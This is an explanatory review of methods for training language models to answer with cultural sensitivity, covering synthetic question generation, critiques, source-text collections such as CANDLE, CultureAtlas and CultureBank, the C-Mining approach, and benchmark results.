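# Training language models for cultural sensitivity with synthetic questions and multilingual critiques

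## What culture training is meant to fix, and the tools it uses

Culture training is further training meant to help a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer well for people of many cultures. Language models learn mostly from English text, and their answers tend to reflect the customs and opinions of the English-speaking world. Writing corrections by hand for every country would cost too much, so researchers often have a stronger model write the training material, which can include questions about a culture, good answers and, in some methods, comments on the weaker model's mistakes. It is not yet clear how much this improves a model's handling of culture, or whether it weakens the model's general reasoning.

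*CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the fault it aims to repair with a question about Chinese philosophy: which school stresses natural change and is associated with naturalism? The model named the Yin-Yang school, which explains the world through two opposed principles that turn into each other, when asked in Chinese, but Daoism when asked in English. The researchers count the Chinese answer as right and the English one as wrong. Marking the English answer wrong is a little harsh, since Daoism also prizes natural change and the question depends on knowing that historians writing in English call the Yin-Yang school the School of Naturalists. Still, the model was inconsistent, because it contained the expected answer but produced it only when asked in Chinese.

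*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), an evaluation of GPT-4's judgments about social norms, notes that models usually assume a Western or even a US setting when an English prompt gives no cultural context. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in newer models. In *The Culture Within*, they asked three open models for advice on everyday situations from 75 countries without naming the country. The advice fitted the local norm 22 to 26 percentage points more often for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand than for the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

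### Three meanings of cultural alignment

Researchers use "cultural alignment" for at least three abilities: knowing facts about a culture, following its norms when giving advice, and answering survey questions with the values that people there report. A model can do well at one and badly at another.

Cultural knowledge covers facts about customs, norms, objects and everyday life, so an answer about them can be right or wrong. The training data comes from encyclopedia articles and collections of short statements. Testing is fairly easy because testers can compare a model's answer to each question with a reference answer, which they treat as correct.

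Following a norm takes more than knowing it, because the user may never mention it. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for advice on sunscreen. In some places a good reply would also mention what clothing people expect, but a model can know the dress norm without noticing that it is relevant to a sunscreen question. So the training data must pair situations with fitting behaviour, and the test must cover whole replies.

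The clearest evidence that a model can know a cultural norm without following it comes from an experiment by Arif and colleagues on prompts that contain a false claim, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts as soon as they receive them. On a sample of 400 situations, one model gave suitable advice 59 percent of the time when the prompt contained no claim and 18 percent of the time when it contained the false one. When the researchers blocked the rest of the network from using the false sentence, the rate rose back to 58 percent, which shows that the model had the relevant knowledge but had followed the prompt instead.

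They also report that models pick the right behaviour from two options more often than they produce it in free text, 76 to 87 percent of the time against 58 to 75 percent when the prompt names the country. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing scores 50 percent on a two-option question. The usual correction for guessing lowers the two-option range to about 51 to 75 percent, which leaves hardly any gap.

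Cultural values are the attitudes that people in a group report, usually in a questionnaire such as the World Values Survey, which is conducted in dozens of countries. These questions have no wrong answers. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) includes in its training data the survey's statement that men make better political leaders than women. The target answer is "Disagree" for English-speaking culture and "Strongly agree" for Arabic culture, which is represented by responses from Jordan and Iraq. Researchers test a model's values by asking it such questions and measuring how far its answers are from a country's. Because this test compares averages, *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) raises the concern that a model could score well by giving every member of a group the same views.

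Reported values also give little guidance on what to do. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, point out that nobody knows how a rating of the importance of family, on a scale from 1 to 4, should bear on a practical task such as spotting offensive posts. When they trained models on survey answers alone, the models for different cultures behaved much alike. Adding descriptions of norms in concrete situations made them more distinct. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, found a similar gap in people. They collected judgments from more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted which value participants put first in a particular situation. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) cites earlier work in which models recognised that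 countries differ in values but seldom adjusted their answers.

Whichever ability they want to train, researchers need a stand-in for "a culture", and they nearly always use a country or a language. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, a review of more than 50 papers, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) accepts that such stand-ins are to some extent unavoidable but warns against treating a small part of a culture as the whole.

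### The training tools

A situation from Arif and colleagues can illustrate most of the tools. At a birthday party in Indonesia, a guest hands the host a wrapped present. The local norm is for the host to put it aside and open it later.

Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) follows Self-Instruct, a recipe in which a language model reads a small stock of hand-written instructions (175 in the original) and produces many more like them. For culture training, researchers usually give the stronger model (here, the generator model) a source text such as "In Indonesia, people do not open gifts immediately", and it writes the birthday question and a reference answer. This is still standard practice. For their November 2026 paper on norms, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the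 scenarios for 1,290 training examples, starting from 610 norms.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the target model, the one that the researchers want to improve, to reproduce given answers. For a question $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ (words or pieces of words), training lowers

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token after everything before it. Suppose the reference answer begins "Put the present aside" and the model gives "aside" a probability of 10 percent. That token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 60 percent, it adds 0.5. SFT only offers answers to copy, and nothing in the formula marks any answer as bad.

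Direct preference optimization (DPO) fills that gap. It trains on pairs of answers to the same question, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$: "put it aside" and "open it right away". The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

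$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly changes from the frozen copy affect the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the better answer about 7 times as likely as before (a logarithm of 2) and the worse one about 20 times less likely (a logarithm of −3), then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket comes to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less likely, provided the worse one's probability drops by a larger factor.

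Changing all the weights of a model takes a lot of memory and computing time. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In place of a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, the setting Feng and colleagues use, adds 131,072 weights, or less than 1 percent. Adapters are also easy to swap. Adilazuarda and colleagues train one for each of ten cultures and switch on the one that fits the question.

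A critique describes what an answer gets wrong or leaves out compared with the reference answer. If the target model's answer is that the Indonesian host should unwrap the present on the spot, the critique might read, "The answer recommends opening the gift at once, but hosts in Indonesia usually wait." Feng and colleagues include such critiques in the model's training input.

A reward model scores or ranks answers, providing a training signal without a person reading each one. For the birthday question, it should rank "open it later" above "open it now". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, describe two designs. A classifier-based reward model gives each answer a single number, while a generative one is a language model that writes out its assessment. When they had reward models pick the one suitable answer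 out of four, the models did worse on questions about values than on those about knowledge, safety or language. Most of the models also relied on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture's name, which is a serious flaw in a tool for training cultural understanding.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. The same weights serve every task, and a training loss computed on questions about gifts doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at algebra. Adilazuarda and colleagues saw what looks like a bad case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, fell from 45 to 20 after training on cultural norms alone, even though they had used LoRA adapters. They suspect that the model had become worse at following instructions, which would lower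 its score whether or not it still knew the facts. Training on survey answers and norms together gave a score of 50.

### How the method developed

The first methods, in 2024, took their material from surveys and social media. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword 50 questions from the World Values Survey while keeping each culture's answer, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the result for about $6 a model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) thought formal sources miss much of everyday life, so for *CultureBank* they condensed TikTok comments about culture shock into some 12,000 short descriptions of behaviour. After a first round of SFT, they trained the model again on about 2,000 items on which it did poorly, so their method already targeted a model's own weak spots. Xu and colleagues used the least outside data. They started with survey questions, then had the model write its own and trained it on those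 where its answer changed when it was told which country to speak for.

Feng and colleagues combined several of these approaches in CulFiT. They drew on the TikTok collection and two similar ones, wrote critiques of the target model's mistakes, and translated the data into the languages of the cultures concerned. They presented the work in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Later that year, *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* extended fine-tuning on cultural norms to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

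Much of the 2026 work re-examines assumptions behind the earlier methods. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *C-Mining* that a generator model falls back on stereotypes unless its source texts give it specific material to work from. They search for concepts that have no close counterpart in other languages, such as the Chinese *Jianghu*, a distinct social and moral order in ancient China. Yao and colleagues question the training signals, arguing that synthetic answers reflect a model's guesses about what members of a culture think, and that preference ratings mix agreement about values with a liking for fluent or well-formatted text. Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to supply it with the relevant norms.

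### The procedure in outline

The steps below follow CulFiT. Other methods leave some of them out or do them differently.

1. The researchers choose source texts: statements about customs in this case, survey items or online posts in others.
2. The generator model merges related statements into a paragraph, writes a question that the paragraph can answer, and writes the reference answer from it.
3. The target model answers the same question.
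4. The generator model splits both answers into knowledge units, which are short checkable statements, compares them, and writes a critique of the target model's answer.
5. The generator model translates the question, both answers and the critique into a language of the culture. It then translates them back into English to check that the meaning survived (back-translation).
6. In SFT, the target model receives the question, its own earlier answer and the critique, and learns to produce the reference answer.
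7. A score named cultural F1 measures how well an answer's knowledge units match those of the reference answer. The researchers use it to select pairs of better and worse answers for DPO. Elsewhere, native speakers or a reward model do the ranking.
8. The researchers test the trained model on cultural knowledge, on how close its values lie to those that people report, and on general reasoning.

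## Choosing the texts that the training data is built from

The generator model works from the source text, so a mistake in that text becomes an answer that the target model learns to copy. CulFiT has no effective check for such mistakes. Feng and colleagues have the generator model check that each paragraph of merged statements can answer the question written from it, but a false paragraph can pass that check as easily as a true one. The accuracy of the training data therefore depends largely on whoever compiled the source texts. Most researchers have used survey items, statements from web pages, Wikipedia sentences or social-media comments. In April 2026 Zeng and colleagues added terms mined from raw text.

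### Ready-made collections

The main advantage of surveys is that the answers come from people chosen to represent a country. A training entry made from the World Values Survey pairs a statement with a country or culture and the typical answer there. There are few survey items, though, and rewording the 50 that Li and colleagues used adds text but no new topics. The items cover opinions on matters like religion, work and politics, and contain little about what to bring to a dinner or when to open a present. A single answer per country also hides disagreement, because the model learns only "agree" for a statement that 60 percent of people agree with.

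The web offers far more material, but most of it is useless for this purpose. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, built the collection CANDLE from 365 million English web pages. Each entry consists of a sentence, such as "Tofu is a major ingredient in many East Asian cuisines", labeled with a cultural group and an aspect of its culture. For the food of 196 countries, they started with 8 billion sentences, of which 300 million mentioned a country. Rules that reject personal experiences and one-off events left 13 million, and a classifier for sentences about food left 769,000. They then clustered sentences with the same meaning and dropped the weaker clusters, leaving 8,800. The whole collection has 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters, and GPT-3 wrote a one-sentence summary of each cluster.

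Typical faults in CANDLE are empty praise ("German beer is good"), restaurant advertising, and animal breeds with a place in their name, such as the German Shepherd. One engineer spent a day writing about 200 patterns to catch these, including one that rejects any sentence containing "the menu". Crowd workers then rated a sample of the entries about places. They found 84 percent at least somewhat plausible and 61 percent at least somewhat distinctive. These ratings are weak evidence, because the raters often disagreed and most workers on the platform lived in the United States or India, while the entries came from all over the world. Nguyen and colleagues warn against using the entries in other systems without a further thorough review.

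Wikipedia is cleaner, since its editors correct each other. In *No Culture Left Behind*, Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) started from each country's pages on topics such as holidays, dining and marriage and followed links up to two steps away. They added the local-language versions of these pages, translated into English. A classifier then removed sentences about single events, and a language model labeled each remaining sentence with the region, ethnic group, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation of the people it concerned. The result, CultureAtlas, contains 127,000 general statements, for example that married people in southern China give red envelopes at New Year to unmarried people, mostly children. This detail is useful because the custom differs in other parts of the country.

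But an encyclopedia contains many facts that have little to do with how people behave. For example, one CultureAtlas entry is about personal pronouns in Shanghainese, which do not distinguish gender or case. Coverage is also very uneven. The collection has about 42,400 statements specific to some part of the United States and 800 for Bangladesh, which has about half as many people. It has none for Jamaica, Haiti, Syria or Iceland. Wikipedia has plenty of material on Iceland, so some of these gaps are probably due to a fault in the collection process. Fung and colleagues report that 93 percent of the finished statements passed a human check, but they sampled only ten items for each processing step. The judges knew the United States, China, Korea and India, so the check is weak evidence of the quality of entries on smaller countries.

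Shi and colleagues criticise web and Wikipedia collections for presenting customs as if everyone followed them. Each entry in their CultureBank has separate fields for the group, the setting, the people involved and what they do, plus a level of agreement. One entry, with an agreement of 0.8, describes Norwegian families eating sweets only on Saturdays. The researchers used a model to extract these fields from about 400,000 TikTok comments, clustered similar results, kept clusters of at least five and had another model summarise each one. They later added another 11,000 entries from Reddit in the same way.

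The agreement level is a good idea but easy to misread, because it gives the share of comments in a group that endorse the custom, and the commenters may be tourists. One entry says the people of Alabama enjoy visiting "In and Out", presumably the California burger chain In-N-Out, and has an agreement level of 1.0. The focus on culture shock also favours whatever surprises outsiders, and the TikTok comments were all in English. Four annotators checked 200 of the entries and found about 85 percent meaningful. The rest include one in which Americans in France "experience culture shock". The annotators checked only whether related information existed online, not whether the entries were true, so a common stereotype would easily pass.

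Feng and colleagues use CANDLE and CultureAtlas for supervised fine-tuning and CultureBank for the preference pairs. They merge statements on the same topic because culture doesn't come up in conversation as isolated assertions. Merging gives the generator model more material but doesn't remove errors.

It takes less work to skip outside texts and generate the statements with a language model. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) does this to obtain chains of if-then statements about what people do, why, and what follows. But nobody can trace a wrong statement to its source. Such statements also used to be bland. Nguyen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 about clothing in China and got the statement that people there wear coats and scarves in winter. They then had GPT-3 guess a country from five statements with the country's name removed. It was right 75 percent of the time with CANDLE's statements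 and 58 percent with its own. Newer models would probably write more specific statements, but their mistakes would be just as hard to trace.

### Mining terms that have no counterpart elsewhere

Zeng and colleagues wanted source texts that neither people nor language models had selected. Their method, C-Mining, uses a multilingual encoder, a model that converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even in different languages. "Apple" therefore lies close to its translations, whereas a term like *Jianghu* should lie mostly among other Chinese terms. C-Mining searches for these single-language neighbourhoods in five steps.

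1. **Filter.** The researchers take 3 million English Wikipedia entries and 1 million each in Chinese, Japanese, German, Spanish and French. They discard entries for dates, numbers and measurements.
2. **Embed.** The encoder turns each entry's title and first paragraph into an embedding. Within each language, a clustering algorithm sorts the entries into broad themes.
3. **Keep typical entries.** For each entry $m$, they compute the average distance to its five nearest neighbours, $\delta_m = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j}\lVert \mathbf{e}_m - \mathbf{e}_j\rVert$, where $\mathbf{e}$ is the embedding. An entry stays if its distance is below the median for its theme, so about half of them go.
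4. **Prefer coherent articles.** They measure how similar each paragraph is to every paragraph in the article and turn the similarities for paragraph $i$ into shares $P_{i,j}$ that add up to 1. The article's score is the average entropy, $H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j P_{i,j}\log P_{i,j}$, where $n$ is the number of paragraphs. It is high when all the paragraphs are about equally related, and the method favours articles with high scores.
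5. **Cluster across languages.** They pool the remaining entries from all six languages and cluster them again. A cluster $G$ survives if it has at least 5 entries and one language $l$ makes up more than 80 percent of them:

$$\gamma(G, l) = \frac{\text{entries of } G \text{ in language } l}{\text{all entries of } G} > 0.8.$$

A cluster of nine Chinese entries and one Japanese entry scores 0.9 and is kept, but a cluster of eight Chinese and two Japanese entries would score exactly 0.8 and be discarded. The generator model, Qwen3-235B, then receives the most central terms of each remaining cluster and writes multiple-choice, true/false and open questions about them. This produced 50,000 training examples.

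The fourth step favours long articles, a side effect that Zeng and colleagues do not discuss. The entropy of $n$ shares can't exceed $\log n$, so an article with two paragraphs scores at most 0.69, however coherent it is, while one with twenty can reach 3.0. Cultures whose articles are short will therefore tend to be underrepresented. The last step also has a weakness, because a topic can be confined to one language without being cultural. For example, German Wikipedia presumably has many entries on small railway stations that no other edition covers.

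Professional translators rated the mined terms from 0 to 4 for cultural specificity, without knowing which method had produced them, and scored them above CultureAtlas entries in all six languages. But the rating criteria were whether a term is exclusive to one group and needs explaining to outsiders, which is close to what the algorithm selects for. The result suggests that C-Mining finds the kind of terms it was designed to find, but it doesn't show whether those terms make better training data.

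### How much the source texts affect the result

To find out, Zeng and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on data from four methods. CultureLLM is the survey method of Li and colleagues, and CultureSPA is the self-questioning method of Xu and colleagues. The other two are CultureBank and C-Mining.

Zeng and colleagues used four tests of cultural understanding. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,696 questions about 45 regions and had five annotators check each one. Zeng and colleagues used its hard version, which has 1,228 questions. To get a question right, the model must correctly judge all four options as true or false, so a score of 35 percent is well above chance. BLEnD has over 50,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 cultures. CultureScope and SAGE mix several kinds of question.

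| Model and training data | CulturalBench-Hard | CultureScope | SAGE | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 34.75 | 80.64 | 93.19 | 77.12 |
| with CultureLLM | 38.99 | 77.75 | 90.02 | 74.75 |
| with CultureBank | 40.13 | 82.56 | 96.23 | 77.75 |
| with CultureSPA | 30.18 | 82.23 | 92.46 | 78.69 |
| with C-Mining | 40.78 | 82.65 | 96.59 | 80.94 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 44.62 | 82.07 | 95.01 | 82.63 |
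| with random Wikipedia entries | 43.31 | 83.22 | 96.84 | 81.13 |
| with C-Mining up to step 4 | 44.83 | 83.39 | 95.16 | 83.38 |
| with all of C-Mining | 46.98 | 84.38 | 97.57 | 85.81 |

Culture training can make a model worse on some cultural tests. Training on the survey data raised the 7B model's score on CulturalBench-Hard by about 4 points but lowered its scores on the other three tests. CultureSPA lowered its scores on two tests.

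C-Mining came first on all four tests, but its lead over CultureBank was tiny except on BLEnD. On CulturalBench-Hard, it led by 0.65 points, or eight questions. Zeng and colleagues report a BLEnD gain of 3.13 points over the untrained 7B model, but the gain works out to 3.82 from the scores in their table and text.

The comparison is also a poor test of source texts because the methods differ in many other ways. A large, recent model wrote C-Mining's questions, and many of them were true/false or multiple-choice, like the questions in the tests, so some of C-Mining's advantage may come from practice with the format. Zeng and colleagues also don't report how many examples the other methods used.

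The experiment on the larger model, Qwen3-32B, is more convincing because it changed only the choice of source texts. Using random Wikipedia entries lowered the score on CulturalBench-Hard from 44.62 to 43.31 and on BLEnD from 82.63 to 81.13. The first drop is only about 16 questions and could be chance, but BLEnD is so large that the second is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. The full method scored higher than the version with random entries, by 3.67 points on CulturalBench-Hard and 4.68 on BLEnD.

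The random entries did help on the other two tests, however, accounting for half of C-Mining's total gain on CultureScope and about 70 percent on SAGE. Much of the improvement there seems to come from training on well-written questions of any kind. Good source texts matter most on BLEnD, where the cross-language step alone added 2.43 points.

Zeng and colleagues tried thresholds of 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent and got the best results at 80. At 40 percent, the 7B model fell well below its untrained score, and at 100 percent almost no clusters were left to train on. They appear to have picked the threshold by its test results, so the scores in the table may be slightly inflated. They also report that general ability, measured by a small multilingual exam, held steady.

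C-Mining's main advantage may be its low cost. Zeng and colleagues estimate that finding source texts among 1 million raw entries, or about 500 million tokens, would cost $11 with their method, $1,750 with a language model and over $50,000 by hand. The $11 covers graphics processors rented at spot rates, which are discounted prices for spare capacity. The language model estimate uses GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the manual estimate assumes 5 cents an entry. None of the estimates includes the cost of writing the questions afterwards.

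Zeng and colleagues give CultureBank as the example of extraction by a language model, but Shi and colleagues did that extraction with an open model, Llama-2-70B, on 32 processors for four days. At a dollar per processor-hour, processing the 400,000 comments would cost about $3,000. The saving may therefore be larger than Zeng and colleagues claim, at least compared with methods from 2024.

### How much ordinary training data is about culture

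Special collections would matter less if ordinary training data contained enough cultural content. To measure how much it contains, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues had Command A, a language model from Cohere, label 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets (*The Culture Funnel*, June 2026). A sample counted as cultural if it involved knowledge about a culture, social norms, preferences or bias, or just mentioned something cultural, such as a holiday or a dish.

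Cultural documents made up 65 percent of a sample of web text like that used for pretraining, a model's first and longest stage of training. Cultural prompts were much less common in datasets for post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. They made up 12 percent of prompts in Dolci Instruct, a large dataset for supervised fine-tuning. The share was 18 percent in UltraFeedback, which contains preference data, and under 1 percent in OpenThoughts, which is used to train models to reason.

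The drop from 65 to 12 percent overstates the difference between web text and post-training data. The labelling model read whole web documents but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a long document has more chances to mention a culture. The researchers also took equal numbers of documents from each language other than English, which makes the web sample more varied than the real web. A fairer comparison is with ShareLM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, where the model again read only what users wrote. In ShareLM, 24 percent of the samples were cultural, about twice the share in Dolci's prompts.

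The labels are rough. When three people labelled the same samples for culture, their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. The category is also broad, since nearly 95 percent of translation requests counted as cultural. A gap of a few percentage points between datasets therefore means little, but labelling errors can hardly explain why OpenThoughts is below 1 percent.

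The paper also describes preference data as less cultural than fine-tuning data, although the overall cultural share is 18 percent for the preference data (UltraFeedback) and 12 percent for the fine-tuning data (Dolci). The description holds within most subject areas. In the humanities, for instance, the share is 36 percent for UltraFeedback and 49 percent for Dolci. Dolci's overall share is lower because 42 percent of its sample is mathematics, which is hardly ever cultural.

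Adding more languages did not raise the share of cultural material much, but it brought in more places. Even within a language, a few countries dominate. Of the cultural documents in Spanish that the model could link to a country, 32 percent were about Spain, 13 percent each about Mexico and Argentina, and roughly 4 percent each about Colombia and Chile. This is a problem for C-Mining, which treats everything in Spanish as one group.

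Sahu and colleagues conclude that prompting can't bring out cultural knowledge that a model never acquired, and that developers should choose cultural material deliberately at every stage of training. Filtering existing data did not work well. They translated part of Dolci into 66 languages, kept the 15 percent labelled as cultural and trained a small multilingual model on it. The model's score on NormAd, a test of social norms, rose by 0.2 points, but its scores fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD and 5 points on a mathematics test. They suggest that purpose-built cultural collections may be better for adapting a finished model.

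A second experiment used all the data, with the labels written into the examples, to train a model that had not yet had post-training. The NormAd score rose by 8 points compared with the same training without labels, but the BLEnD score still fell by 1 point. The labels seem to help a model apply norms without teaching it new facts.

### Auditing a collection

The faults above suggest a few checks to make before any question-writing begins.

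1. **Coverage.** Count the entries for each country and divide by its population. Look into every zero, since it may be a collection error. For large countries, count regions and ethnic groups as well.
2. **Duplicates.** Group entries with the same meaning, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and draw training examples from the groups. CANDLE has about 18 sentences per group on average, so drawing from the raw sentences would repeat the most popular facts many times.
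3. **Commercial text.** Search for phrases such as "the menu" and for brand names. Drop any group of statements that comes from only one or two websites.
4. **Generic statements.** Remove the country's name and see whether a reader or a model can still guess it. If the statement would fit almost anywhere, it teaches nothing about the country.
5. **Stereotypes.** The guessing test is no help here, because a stereotype gives the country away at once. Have people from the group read a random sample and mark what is false, outdated or true of only a few. With 200 entries and a fault rate near 15 percent, the estimate will usually be within 5 points of the true rate. Small groups need samples of their own, or the large countries will hide their faults.

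## Generating culture questions and reference answers

The generator model has to turn a statement such as "In Indonesia, people do not open gifts immediately" into a question that somebody might ask and an answer worth copying, because the statement alone gives a model no question to practise answering. Researchers can steer this step with prompts and with checks on the output, and CulFiT relies mostly on prompts.

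### How CulFiT writes a question and its answer

Feng and colleagues put each paragraph of merged statements into a prompt, along with the cultural group, the topic and the name of the source. The generator model is told to write a single question that follows three rules. The factuality rule requires the question to be based only on the paragraph. The specificity rule requires it to cover the paragraph's main idea without being too general. The coverage rule requires the model to find as many separate points in the paragraph as it can and build the question from them. This last rule encourages long, detailed questions that few users would type.

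The generator model first checks that the question can be answered from the paragraph. It then writes the reference answer from the paragraph and adds three labels: the cultural group, the topic and the group's main language. Feng and colleagues count these labels as extra knowledge units when they score answers. They reason that a culturally aware model should identify the setting of a question, and that short facts like these are easy to check.

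The labels are also easy to get right, since the question usually names the country. Suppose a reference answer has seven knowledge units and a model's answer covers two of them, or 29 percent. If the model also gets all three labels right, it covers five units out of ten, or 50 percent.

The procedure produced 25,344 English question-answer pairs for supervised fine-tuning. They span about 3,000 topics, so each topic has roughly eight questions.

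### One good question and two weak ones

One published question is about how hijab rules differ between Gaza, Iran, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and what social tensions the differences reflect. It comes from GlobalCultureQA, a test set that Feng and colleagues built with the same procedure. According to the reference answer, Iran banned veils in 1936 and made Islamic dress compulsory after the 1979 revolution, while in Indonesia the obligation applies particularly in Aceh province, under local Sharia law. This is a good question because the answer differs by place, and general remarks about respecting local customs would not answer it.

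Even so, the reference answer wrongly describes the Unified Leadership, which opposed compulsory hijab in Gaza, as a jihadist group. It was a coalition of mostly secular factions that helped lead the first Palestinian uprising in the late 1980s. CulFiT's check could not have caught the mistake if it was already in the source text. The labels don't fit well either, because the answer format has only one field for language and the four places have three main languages between them.

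Another question from the same test set is about how kin selection influences altruism towards close relatives in France. Kin selection is a theory from evolutionary biology that animals help their relatives because they share genes with them. According to the reference answer, researchers have confirmed this tendency across various cultures, so the answer contains nothing specific to France. Replacing "France" with "Japan" and checking whether the answer still holds would have caught this problem.

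Training on questions like this may lead a model to invent national differences. The answer from Llama 3.1 without CulFiT training included the sensible caveat that there was little research specifically on France, and it got a cultural F1 of 0.31. The CulFiT model's answer accepted the premise and scored 0.89. Feng and colleagues present this as a success and call the caveat vague and incorrect.

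The third example is a question about how a hand-tufted rug called "Whisper", made with English wool blends and traditional Chinese techniques, reflects China's rich textile heritage. The source text was probably a product page. The reference answer also reads like advertising, praising "exceptional craftsmanship" and products that "stand out in the market". A search for brand names in the source texts would probably have caught this example, as would a check for loaded questions, since the question presupposes that the rug reflects Chinese heritage. The question is also 31 words long and contains most of its own answer.

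Both weak questions follow all three rules, and a paragraph on kin selection or on the rug can answer them. No rule requires the answer to depend on the culture or to be something anyone would want to know, although the prompt introduces the generator model as an expert in cultural questions.

### Rewording survey questions

In CultureLLM, Li and colleagues only reword survey questions, so they need no new answers. GPT-4 first rewrites each question with different sentence structures. A filter keeps a new sentence only if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is above 0.8, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. A program then marks the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the remaining sentences, replaces some of them with synonyms that GPT-4 suggests, and runs the filter again. With five rewritten sentences per question and two versions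 of each, 50 survey questions yield 500 new ones.

The filter is not strict enough. One survey item is about wanting to make one's parents proud, but a version that passed was about bringing "vanity" to one's parents, so the surveyed answer no longer fits. Fifty people with a strong background in English rated how well 100 new questions matched the originals, averaging 4.60 out of 5, so some may contain similar mistakes. GPT-4, which had written the sentences, gave 4.99.

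This method can use real survey data to teach a model which opinion is typical of a country, but not the reasons for the opinion or what people do in practice. When Li and colleagues used more rewording to go from 500 generated questions to 1,000, performance declined on all the tasks they tested. They suspect overfitting, which is plausible with only 50 opinions to learn.

### Having models play people from different cultures

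To get more varied material, three of the same researchers and their co-authors turned survey questions into conversations. In *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 plays both characters. One is always Lily, who represents English-speaking culture and leads the conversation. The other character, such as Abdul for Arabic culture, represents one of eight cultures. They discuss one of 4,100 questions from the World Values Survey and the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

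The prompt includes the surveyed answer and instructs the characters to stick to it. Without this instruction, Abdul expressed views that contradicted those of Arab respondents. GPT-4 then extracts the second character's opinions from the dialogue and decides whether each one follows from the surveyed answer, contradicts it or is irrelevant. It keeps those that follow, rewrites and rechecks those that contradict the answer, and drops the rest. A clustering algorithm then groups similar opinions, and the researchers keep one from each group, leaving 41,000 training examples.

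The conversations add reasons to the survey answers. In one, "Strongly agree" is followed by the explanation that pleasing parents and elders is a sign of respect and love. The survey supports only the agreement, and GPT-3.5 made up the reason. The check against the surveyed answer can't separate true reasons from false ones, because both are consistent with agreeing. The extraction step adds to the problem by turning one fictional man's remarks into claims about "the Arabian" in general. Because Lily takes part in every conversation between cultures, the data probably emphasizes how each culture differs from the English-speaking world.

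Li and colleagues tested each step of CulturePark on tasks such as detecting hate speech and spam. For Arabic, training on the extracted opinions raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.370 to 0.451. Checking the opinions against the survey raised it to 0.486, and removing duplicates raised it to 0.514. For Portuguese, the whole procedure added only 0.01. These tasks are a poor test of the generated reasons, because a model can recognise spam without knowing why people want to please their parents.

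### Keeping questions whose answers change

For CultureSPA, Xu and colleagues generated questions with the same model they would train, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They started with 260 questions from the World Values Survey on 13 topics. The prompt for each new question included five examples on the same topic, three from the survey and two that the model had generated earlier. The model generated 13,000 questions, and the researchers removed 153 for faults such as answer options that did not match the question.

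The model then answered every question 19 times, once without a cultural background and once as a person from each of 18 countries. If its answer for a country differed from its default answer, the question and the answer for that country became a training example. This happened 62,127 times, or in about 27 percent of cases. Answers changed least for the United States, so the model's default views were already close to what it considers American.

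If the model's answer changes when a question names a culture, such as Kenya's, the new answer may be right or may repeat a stereotype. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that naming a culture brings out both accurate and biased knowledge, but they argue that unchanged answers are more likely to reflect bias. Their experiments partly support this. Training on unchanged answers moved the model further from survey responses in Asia and Africa, and training on changed answers gave the best results overall.

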